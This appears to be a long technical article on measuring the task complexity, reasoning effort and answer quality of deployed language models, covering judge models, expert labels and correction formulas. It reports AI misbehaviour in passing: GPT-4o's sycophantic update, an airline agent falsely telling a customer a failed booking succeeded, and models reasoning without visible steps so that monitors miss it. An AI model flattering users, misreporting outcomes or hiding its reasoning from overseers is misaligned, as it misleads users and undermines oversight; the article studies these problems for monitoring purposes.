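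The method can't score live traffic directly, because a user's request normally arrives once and goes to one model. An operator would have to fit difficulties on stored tasks that many models have attempted, then build an estimator that predicts those values from a task's text. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* gives a language model groups of hard and easy questions, asks for possible explanations of the difference, and keeps the explanations that best account for the difficulty of held-out questions. An operator could use those explanations as a checklist for estimating the difficulty of new requests.

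Fitted difficulties have several weaknesses. Their scale has no natural zero, since adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an operator who wants to compare two separate fits has to include some of the same tasks in both. A question that every model solves, or that none solves, has no finite best-fitting difficulty, and the number that every model solves grows as models improve. The one-parameter formula also assumes that the same questions are hard for all models, which is false when one model is strong at code and another at geography. Difficulties fitted to last year's models may be in the wrong order for this year's.

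### Why the estimator must stay fixed and must not see the answer

Changing the estimator can make difficulty appear to change when the requests have not. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify conversations, whereas Anthropic's previous report had used Sonnet 4. They note that different models can classify the same material differently, though the effects tend to be modest. Even modest effects matter to an operator, because real month-to-month changes in difficulty may be just as small.

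Freezing an estimator means keeping its model version, prompt, settings and input format the same. If the provider retires the model, the operator can score a sample of stored requests with both the old and the new estimator and measure the difference before switching. The estimator should also be a different model from the monitored one, because otherwise a fault that makes answers worse could alter the difficulty scores too.

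The agent's answer has to be kept out of the estimator's input, because otherwise the outcome would affect the complexity score. For example, METR wanted to know how much useful work its staff had done, so it told GPT-5 to count only successful output and give failed or rejected work zero minutes. That suits a study of time saved, but it would mislead a monitor. If an agent completes nine of ten tasks that would each take an engineer an hour, the average estimate is 54 minutes. If a fault then reduces the successes to seven, the average falls to 42 minutes, which looks like easier work even though the agent has got worse.

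Outcomes can also leak into difficulty estimates, because an estimator that reads about 40 failed attempts may rate the task as hard. In Appel and colleagues' data from Anthropic's API, success fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. Good time estimates should produce such a decline, but Claude judged both time and success from the same transcripts, so some of the decline could come from Claude treating failure as a sign of difficulty.

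In a conversation, it is hard to estimate a task's complexity without the model's answers affecting the estimate, because each later user message responds to the model's last one. For example, "It still doesn't work" is both a new request and evidence of failure. The safest approach is to use only the opening request and the files as they were when the user sent it, though this can miss details because people often start vaguely and explain what they want later. Operators can make a second estimate from the full transcript to investigate individual cases, as long as they use the estimate from the opening request to assign the task's complexity level.

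### How real traffic has changed

Anthropic has published several measurements of its own traffic, which differ by product. One paper, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and estimated what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, guided by real job postings. Over the seven months, the estimated value rose by about 25% for the typical task and 27% for the average session.

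Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. This shift in the kind of work can't explain the whole rise in value, because value also rose within each of the main kinds of work, by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it.

The seven-month period includes the first weeks of the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, so users were bringing more valuable work to the tool while parts of it were getting worse. Success rates in sessions that produced code still rose over the period, but a long upward trend can easily hide a two-week fault.

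Value is only a rough substitute for difficulty. Renaming variables in 500 files by hand could cost a client a lot without being hard. Anthropic calls the prices coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time. The estimates also fail the blindness test, because the same opening request could lead to a more valuable transcript if newer models completed more of what people asked for. Anthropic found that over 90% of sessions labelled as writing or changing code showed code changes in automatic logs. That supports the labels for kinds of work but can't confirm the prices.

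Tasks on Claude.ai became slightly simpler over part of the same period. In its next Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared November 2025 with February 2026. The average education needed to understand users' prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the estimated time a person would need to do the tasks fell by about two minutes. The share of personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. By contrast, Claude judged people slightly less able to do the tasks without AI. An average across chat and coding would have hidden both trends, so an operator with several products should track complexity separately for each.

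The unit of measurement can also distort measured complexity. Claude Code divides a programming job into many small API calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks. As more customers use agents, the average API call could look simpler even as the underlying projects grow. Scoring whole sessions avoids this, but Anthropic's API records contain no information linking calls to each other.

Success rates depend on the user as well as the task. Claude.ai users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was still about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when it also controlled for the model, type of use and country. Experienced users may have learned to write better prompts, or people who got poor results may have left. Either way, an influx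 of new users could lower average success even if the system and task complexity stayed the same. Fixed-mix quality based on complexity alone would not correct for this, so it makes sense to treat new and long-standing users as separate slices.

Users also choose tasks based on what they expect the model to handle. Appel and colleagues note that observed success might not improve with a better model, because people may give it harder versions of the same kind of task. A blind complexity score can detect some of that shift.

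### Counting tokens, steps and tool calls

The number of reasoning tokens is the most widely available measure of reasoning effort. Operators should log it separately from answer length, because otherwise an instruction to write shorter replies could look like a cut in reasoning. Token counts from different models are not directly comparable, since developers divide text into tokens differently. For this reason, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured reasoning traces in characters.

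For agents, tool call counts reflect work that token counts can miss. One short command may start a large set of tests that runs for several minutes. In the Claude Code study, each prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. A prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert's session. This gap appeared within every kind of work and every band of task value. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. A jump in tool calls may therefore mean that more of the users are experts or that users are delegating more decisions.

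Counting reasoning steps is harder because the operator has to decide where each step ends. Feng and colleagues split each trace into chunks at certain keywords and used a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, to label each chunk as either progress or review (checking, restating or undoing earlier work). Its labels matched human labels 90% of the time.

They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of steps and mark the branches the model had abandoned. The failed-step fraction is the number of abandoned steps divided by the total number of steps. If a trace has 16 steps and the model abandons a branch containing four of them, the fraction is 0.25. "Failed" means only that the model abandoned the step, so a trace can have a fraction of zero and still end in a wrong answer.

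Simple word counts take little computation. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) counts hedges such as "wait" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters, explicit self-corrections and repeated five-word sequences, and also measures variety of vocabulary. An update that changes a model's writing style could shift these measures without changing its reasoning. They may also vary with the task. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) finds that, on the MATH set of competition problems, steps proposing a hypothesis take up more of the trace as problems get harder. An operator should therefore compare the structure and length of traces only between tasks of similar complexity.

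### Does a longer trace mean a harder task?

Across different tasks, trace length increases only weakly with difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* compares how long people took on each visual puzzle in the H-ARC dataset with how much the models wrote. For five reasoning models, the rank correlation was between 0.16 and 0.30, which accounts for at most about 9% of the variation in rank. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlation was −0.05.

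*m2sv* (2026), which tests whether models can match a street photograph to a map, found that the reasoning traces of Google's Gemini 3 Pro got longer as items got harder, as expected. Difficulty was based on how long people took. Further training on the task raised the accuracy of the small Qwen3-VL-8B model but made its traces short and nearly the same length at every difficulty. An operator who sorted traffic by trace length could no longer tell easy tasks from hard ones after such training.

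Length may also reflect how familiar a task is. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested this with mazes, where they could calculate difficulty exactly. They defined a maze's difficulty as the number of operations that A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path, needs to solve it. They trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes and the records of A* solving them, so that it learned to write out the search before giving the path.

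On new mazes of the same type, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its trace length roughly followed the true difficulty. The researchers also gave it 100 grids with no walls. It solved only five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. On another unfamiliar type of maze, trace length had no relationship with difficulty. Palod and colleagues conclude that length depends on how close a problem is to the training data, and they extend the warning to large models such as DeepSeek-R1. That is a large extrapolation from a model with 380 million parameters that was copying a search algorithm, and the results for Gemini and the H-ARC puzzles suggest that large models do adapt to difficulty to some extent. Still, a sudden increase in trace length is a good reason to check whether users have brought a new kind of task.

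Trace length is also an unreliable sign of correctness. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts answers to 500 MATH problems into ten groups by trace length. For DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output, the longest traces were a sign of failure. For QwQ-32B, accuracy fell gradually by about 27 points as traces got longer. But Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% right in the group with the longest traces, only a few points below its best group. An alert for long traces could therefore be useful for DeepSeek-R1 but nearly worthless for Qwen3.

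Comparing trace length and accuracy across problems can also mislead, because hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers. Feng and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. Ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each answered 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions 16 times. The team subtracted each question's average trace length and accuracy before calculating the correlation. For most models, the shorter attempts at a given question were more often correct, especially on the harder mathematics questions.

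The failed-step fraction predicted errors more consistently than length did, with a significant correlation for all ten models in both subjects. More review was usually associated with lower accuracy, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics it was associated with higher accuracy. On science, Claude showed no significant relationship between the two across all questions, but it did show one on the hard graduate questions.

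Two experiments suggest that abandoned attempts contribute to wrong answers. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction, accuracy on a mathematics competition improved by up to 10%. When they cut the abandoned branches out of traces that had led to wrong answers, accuracy rose substantially. Earlier mistakes seem to influence the models even after they change course. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so an operator should measure these relationships again on the current model before setting an alarm.

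For live requests, effort still has to be compared on equally complex tasks. Suppose hard coding tasks normally take a median of 8,000 reasoning tokens. If the median rises to 12,000 while the complexity scores stay the same, the model is using 50% more tokens on comparable tasks. The cause might be more abandoned attempts, a higher effort setting or a type of task the complexity estimator doesn't recognise. Falling effort is also ambiguous, because some models write less as tasks approach the limit of their ability.

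Length is also a poor guide to how the model is working. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) tracks the internal states of reasoning models as they write and measures how direct a path those states follow. After correcting for length, the study found that directness rose with difficulty on competitive programming problems for all six reasoning models, with a median correlation of 0.41. For similar models without reasoning training, the median was −0.04. The difference was less clear outside programming. The results suggest that some models change their method on harder problems instead of extending the same one, which a token count would not show. This measurement requires access to the model's internal states, which most customers who rent a model through an API don't have.

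### Fewer tokens without worse answers

The same findings explain how a model can use fewer tokens without losing quality. A model that makes fewer false starts writes less and may also be right more often, as in Feng and colleagues' editing experiment. Extra training on one kind of task can make long exploration unnecessary, as it did for the small Qwen model. A better harness also saves effort, for example by supplying the right file at the start so the agent doesn't have to search for it. Codex version 0.45 made this kind of saving.

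An operator can distinguish more efficient reasoning from a fault by comparing output quality at each complexity level before and after the drop in tokens. If quality holds on both easy and hard tasks, the lower count becomes the new baseline. If quality holds only on easy tasks, the model may be stopping too soon on hard ones. Each new model version needs its own effort baseline.

### The limits of visible reasoning

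Many operators don't have the full trace. OpenAI hides its traces, for example, so customers can measure a trace's length but not the reviewing or abandoned steps within it. Some products show a summary instead. The summary's length depends on the program that writes it, so a change to that program could look like a change in reasoning. People without a direct count have tried to infer the length of hidden traces from other log data.

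Even a complete trace may leave out something that influenced the answer. For example, a model might copy a figure from a comment in a file and then write a derivation that never mentions the comment. Palod and colleagues point out that developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. This reward does not require the intermediate text to be accurate or to match the difficulty of the problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, recommends reading traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed and that the method may stop working as developers change how they build models. A tidy trace with no abandoned steps is likewise weak evidence that the answer is sound.

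Models can also solve increasingly hard problems with no written reasoning. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), added that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that the researchers estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes.

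Models' ability to reason without written steps seems to grow with general progress in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do this better when the base model, before any training in reasoning or conversation, is better at predicting text. Some changes in model design had the same effect. An operator who upgrades to a stronger model may therefore see fewer reasoning tokens on hard tasks because the model no longer needs to write out the steps. If an answer is wrong, the trace may not show where the mistake occurred.

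## How can output quality be measured when nobody has checked the answers?

An operator has to measure the quality of the answers as well as task complexity and reasoning effort. In live traffic nobody has marked the answers right or wrong, so the operator has to rely on evidence that is incomplete, late or biased.

| Measure | Coverage | Delay | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable outcomes, such as tests passed or a refund reversed | Tasks with a definite result | Seconds to months | Low once built | Leaves out work that is hard to check |
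| Expert review | Any task, but few cases | Days | High | Experts disagree with each other |
| Judge model | Nearly all traffic | Minutes | Low to moderate | Accepts plausible errors, reacts to style |
| Explicit ratings | The few users who rate | Minutes to days | Very low | Measures what users like |
| Users' behaviour, such as retries, corrections and abandoned sessions | All sessions | Minutes to weeks | Very low | One action can mean success or failure |
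| Probe set run on production servers | Stored tasks only | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Tasks may differ from what users now ask |

Some operators also use the probabilities a model assigned to its own tokens as a cheap substitute for scoring.

### Results that a program or an expert can check

The most direct evidence comes from checking the result of the work, such as whether a coding agent's program passes its tests or whether an airline's database contains the promised booking. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulated airline case in which the conversation was misleading. The booking tool rejected the payment because the amounts did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the reservation had succeeded. A judge model that read the transcript passed it with high confidence, although a database query would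 have revealed the failure.

These checks can be slow or expensive, and in a live system they can do damage. For instance, the only way to confirm that a cancellation works may be to cancel a real order. Many requests, such as one for advice on a difficult letter, have no result that a program could check.

An operator can run a probe set, a set of questions with known answers, on production servers to test the hardware and routing that users get. But the probes test only the parts of the system they pass through, so probes that are short or bypass the harness can miss faults like those in Claude Code in spring 2026. A small probe set also gives a noisy score.

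Experts can review almost any kind of answer, though they are slow and don't always agree. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, pairs of experts marked whether answers to 101 tasks met a list of criteria. Their agreement was 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How closely judge models match experts

A judge model can read nearly every answer within minutes, and it usually scores them against written criteria. In PRBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.61. GPT-5.4 reached 0.72 on the legal questions in *Legal Research Bench* (2026). In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests models on obscure knowledge, GPT-5.6-Sol reached between 0.82 and 0.88 against three graduate annotators. Judge models can also do much worse. In *LLM-as-a-Judge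 is Bad* (2025), a model marked answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and its marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks.

Many studies report the percentage of identical verdicts, which flatters a judge when most answers are good. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1-p_o}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of identical verdicts and $p_e$ is the share that chance would produce. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of following many instructions at once, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict on 94.5% of the items they judged. But about 90% of items pass under any judge, so two judges would agree about 85% of the time by chance, and kappa was only 0.64. The judges still ranked the 14 tested models almost identically. Such a judge is more useful for comparing averages over thousands of answers than for deciding whether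 one particular answer is bad.

Agreement is least informative when failures are rare. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, checked its judge on 105 answers from five recent models. The judge and the researchers agreed on whether the answer's description was faithful in 102 cases (97%). But the judge had passed all 105 answers, including the only three inaccurate ones, so its kappa works out at zero.

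The operator needs to know what share of good answers the judge passes and what share of bad answers it passes. The counts in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) show that a judge grading GPT-4o's legal answers passed 85% of those that people considered correct and 3% of those they considered wrong. It was too strict, partly because it failed accurate answers that left out details, and it passed 62% of all answers when people considered 72% correct. Other judges are too generous. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) found that judges in three languages tended to credit wrong answers unless the prompt included the correct one. Adding the correct answer reversed as many as 85% of verdicts in some settings.

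### Do judges get worse as tasks get harder?

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check each other's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without seeing the correct answers. They defined a question's difficulty by how often the full set of models solved it, so the measure did not depend on the one model under test.

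As questions got harder, the checkers rejected more correct answers. They often solved the question themselves and compared their solution with the answer they were checking, and their own solutions were more often wrong on hard questions. On those questions, 39% of the rejections of correct answers involved such a mistake. How often the checkers caught wrong answers had no clear relationship with difficulty.

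Stronger models make fewer errors, but a judge misses a larger share of them. As the judge, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips. A strong model that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so its wrong solution looks like a right one.

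*No Free Labels* (2025) tested whether a model can judge responses to questions it can't answer itself. People labelled 1,200 model responses, including many to new business and finance questions, and the study split each judge's verdicts by whether that judge had answered the question correctly. When GPT-4o chose the better of two responses, its agreement with the human labels (kappa) was 0.51 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.28 on the others. Giving it its own answer as a reference widened the gap, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.14. With a reference written by a person, they were 0.86 and 0.80.

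Those judges are now old, and some later results are more encouraging. In *Legal Research Bench*, agreement barely fell when the easiest material was excluded, though that was only four questions on which nearly all the labels were the same. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three strong models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and the share of steps they judged correctly was larger than the share of steps that were correct. A judge that approved every step would make those two shares equal, so the models must have caught more bad steps than they rejected good ones, but they may still have missed most of the bad steps.

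High overall accuracy can hide a weak area. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 was right 97.1% of the time on the full accuracy test but only 63.1% on one part, which contained 52 of its 53 errors. Overall accuracy can also hide weakness on long answers. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was much less reliable on the longest responses when checking whether they were based on the supplied documents.

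Operators most need to detect failures on hard tasks, because quality usually drops there first and users are least able to spot the errors themselves. A judge that is weak on hard tasks makes a drop harder to see there than on easy tasks. The change it reports is the true change multiplied by the difference between the rate at which it passes good answers and the rate at which it passes bad ones. Suppose the share of good answers on hard tasks falls from 70% to 55%. A judge that passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones reports a fall of 9.75 percentage points. If it passes 70% of bad answers instead, it reports a fall of only 3.75 points. A judge that is too strict also understates the fall, reporting 5.25 points if it passes 65% of good answers and 30% of bad ones.

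A correct reference answer helps a judge when only one answer is acceptable. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its success on good and on bad answers) from 0.65 to 0.92. On summaries, where many different answers can be good, the reference instead tended to make the judge object to correct sentences, although that effect was within noise under one of two scoring methods. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that reference solutions removed 85% of the cases in which judges gave too much credit, but raised the number in which they gave too little from 9 to 12. When the reference was wrong, all five judges failed a correct answer for not matching it. Live requests don't come with references, so this method mostly suits probe sets.

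### When a judge notices but no alarm sounds

An operator can lose findings that a judge has already made. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, using program-generated test conversations. In one batch, an automated gate meant to stop bad versions of the agent caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In another batch, of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects.

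The system's internal judge had flagged many of them. Across 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which concerned the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

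The system also scored each turn separately, but the worst defects involved several turns. For example, a customer asks for the total, asks two questions about caffeine and then confirms the order, but the agent has lost track of which order that is. The last reply may look fine on its own. A judge for an agent therefore needs the whole session, a category for each kind of failure that matters and a direct connection to the alarm. Zhang and colleagues studied one company's product, so their catch rates probably don't carry over to other systems.

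### Style, shared errors and changing judges

Model judges react to things other than quality. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better, then swapped the order. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 14.7%. Padding an answer with harmless text swayed the small judge 55% of the time and the MiniMax judges about 13%. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found in its stress tests that changes to formatting reduced reliability more than changes to meaning did. If an operator adds an instruction to write more briefly, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, the judge's score can change even when the answers are equally correct.

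Recent evidence gives less support to the concern that judges favour models from their own developer. *No Free Labels* found that judges passed more wrong answers when the answers were their own. *Legal Research Bench* reports no such leniency, because each judge agreed least with the experts on models from its own provider. But leniency could also cause low agreement, so an operator should compare the judge's false passes on its own provider's models with those on other models.

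Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues had one small judge vote several times on each case, and accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Different models also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median score of three language models matched another kind of judge's wrong answer in 73 of the 84 cases where that judge was confidently wrong.

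Replacing the judge can change the score even when the answers stay the same. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to the 4B version raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one of Yang and colleagues' four datasets. On another, moving all the way to the 32B version lowered it from 77.9% to 76.9%. An operator can't assume that a newer judge will be better on a given kind of traffic, or predict which way the score will move.

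An update to the judge can also hide a real decline in quality. The judge in the earlier example passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so when 90% of answers are good, it passes 88.5% of all answers. If the share of good answers falls to 80% just as the provider releases a new judge that still passes 95% of good answers but now passes 62.5% of bad ones, the pass rate stays at 88.5% (0.76 + 0.125).

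For this reason the operator has to pin the judge's version and settings, as with the complexity estimator, along with the scoring criteria and the program that reads the verdicts. That program needs a rule for unreadable replies, because counting them as failures makes a fault in the judge's output format look like a fall in quality. Pinning a model name doesn't protect against faults on the provider's servers, so it is also worth having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that experts have already marked, since a change in those scores means the judge has changed.

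### Correcting for the judge's errors

An operator who knows how often a judge is wrong can partly undo the effect. If the true share of good answers is $q$, and the judge passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, the observed pass rate is

$$p = 0.95q + 0.30(1-q) = 0.30 + 0.65q$$

At $q = 0.90$, the pass rate is 0.885. If quality falls to 0.80, the pass rate falls to 0.82, so a ten-point decline looks like a 6.5-point decline. The share of bad answers doubles from 10% to 20%, but the share the judge fails rises only from 11.5% to 18%.

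Solving for $q$ gives the true value back:

$$q = \frac{p - 0.30}{0.65}$$

With $p = 0.82$, this is 0.80. In general, the operator subtracts the pass rate for bad answers from the observed pass rate, then divides by the difference between the pass rates for good and bad answers. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

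That division also magnifies noise. With a difference of 0.65, a random error of one point in the observed rate becomes about 1.5 points in the corrected one. With a difference of 0.20, the same error becomes five points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when judges are this weak. A gate that passes everything, like the one on the ordering agent, has a difference of zero, so no formula can recover the true rate from its results.

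The two pass rates have to come from expert-marked answers, and reusing the rates later assumes that they still hold. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that compared points made by different reviewers of scientific papers. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers measured those rates on AI-written reviews and acknowledge that they did not test whether the rates also held for pairs of human reviews.

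The assumption is weakest after a model upgrade, since Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of a stronger model's errors. Suppose an upgrade leaves true quality at 0.90 but raises the share of bad answers that the judge passes from 30% to 80%. The observed pass rate rises to 0.935, and the old correction turns this into 0.98. The operator would report an eight-point improvement even though true quality had not changed.

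A judge's error rates also differ between easy and hard tasks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method for estimating these rates separately for different groups of answers. Complexity levels are a natural choice of groups, and the corrected value for each level can then be used to calculate fixed-mix quality. This requires enough expert labels on hard tasks, where labels are the most expensive to get.

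### Combining many judge scores with a few expert labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating its two pass rates. The judge scores a large number of answers, and experts mark a small random sample that the judge scores too. The average gap between judge and experts in the sample shows how far the judge is off, and the operator subtracts it from the judge's overall average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate as

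$$\hat{q} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the judge's pass rate on the large set, $m$ is the number of answers that experts marked, and $\hat{Y}_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's and the expert's verdicts on answer $j$, with 1 for good and 0 for bad.

Suppose the judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 200, it passes 166 and the experts pass 162. The judge passes 4 too many in 200, or two percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 80%. The judge may be wrong on many individual answers in the sample, but only the difference between its false passes and false fails changes the estimate. A less accurate judge still makes the estimate less precise.

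The formulas of Chen and colleagues also show how much the judge adds. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for this example, where true quality is 0.80 and the judge passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 expert labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, with rates from the same 200 labels | ±6.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.4 points |
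| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | ±4.1 points |

With so few expert labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than using those labels alone. PPI++, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, gives the judge's scores less weight when they are poor predictors of the experts' verdicts. Here it is as precise as about 360 expert labels alone.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no method of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. Operators of the strongest models face this limit most often because they have no better model to use as a judge.

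Prediction-powered inference assumes that the answers experts mark are a random sample of the same traffic and that the experts' verdicts are correct. It does not assume constant error rates, but it needs fresh labels for each period. In the earlier example, the judge understates quality by 1.5 points when true quality is 0.90 and overstates it by two points when true quality is 0.80. An operator who applied the first month's gap to the second month would report 0.835 instead of 0.80. With Rogan–Gladen, the operator can reuse the judge's measured rates from month to month if its behaviour is stable.

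Selecting answers at random for expert review conflicts with sending experts the most doubtful cases. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that the cases that are hard for LLM judges only partly overlap with those that are hard for people, and suggested sending people the cases that are hard for the judge but easy for a person. This uses experts' time well, but averaging those labels as if the cases were typical would make the system look worse than it is. The operator can keep a separate random sample for estimating quality, or record each answer's chance of selection and weight the labels to compensate.

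### The ChatGPT update that users liked

User ratings are easy to collect and reflect what users want, but they can reward the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

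The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before OpenAI released the new version of its model, its standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test comparing ratings, preferences and usage, the small group of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than these testers' impressions and released the new version.

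OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong. Engineers changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

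The thumbs-up ratings were not an independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn them. A larger A/B test would not have helped either, because it would only have measured users' preference for flattery more precisely. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over testers' concerns even when the metrics look good, and it has added tests for sycophancy. Operators monitoring a live system can similarly keep at least one quality measure out of training and prompt tuning, and have experts look for problems that existing tests don't cover.

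### What users do, and what they complain about

Most users never rate an answer, but every session records what they did next, such as asking again, correcting the model, undoing its edits or leaving. These actions are ambiguous signals of quality. A user who leaves after one answer may have got what they needed or given up, and one who asks for another version may dislike the first or want a choice. An operator should have experts label a sample of sessions to learn what each action usually means in that product, and repeat this after a redesign, because moving a "try again" button can change the retry rate even if answer quality stays the same.

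Users also complain selectively. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. Problems with validity and reliability came up most often, and each chatbot had its own pattern of other complaints. But the study collected top-ranking posts, so its counts depend on what people chose to write about and what others voted up, and don't measure how often any of the chatbots fails.

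Ratings inside a product have the same weakness. Suppose 10% of 1,000 answers are bad, 20% of the users who get a bad answer give it a thumbs-down, and 2% of the others give a thumbs-up. The operator receives 20 negative and 18 positive ratings, so 53% are negative. If the share of bad answers doubles, 71% of ratings are negative. But if quality stays the same and a news story makes dissatisfied users twice as likely to respond, 69% are negative, which is almost impossible to tell from a real decline.

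One partial remedy is to ask randomly selected users for ratings instead of waiting for volunteers, though many will ignore the request. Another is to use complaints to decide where to look and a random sample of answers to estimate how bad the problem is. A sudden rise in complaints, like the one Anthropic saw in late August 2025, deserves an immediate review even if the average score hasn't changed.

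### Private conversations and late results

Expert review requires someone to read users' conversations, which privacy rules or customer contracts may forbid. Privacy rules limited Anthropic's engineers in 2025, for example. An operator can ask users to share a conversation when they report a problem, but experts then see mostly failures, and only those that users noticed.

A judge model can score private conversations inside the secure system and release only totals for each slice of traffic, if the rules allow automated processing and no slice is small enough to identify anyone. Nobody can then check the judge on those same conversations, so the operator has to measure its errors on conversations from users who have agreed to review, or on invented ones like those Zhang and colleagues used. Both may differ from ordinary traffic.

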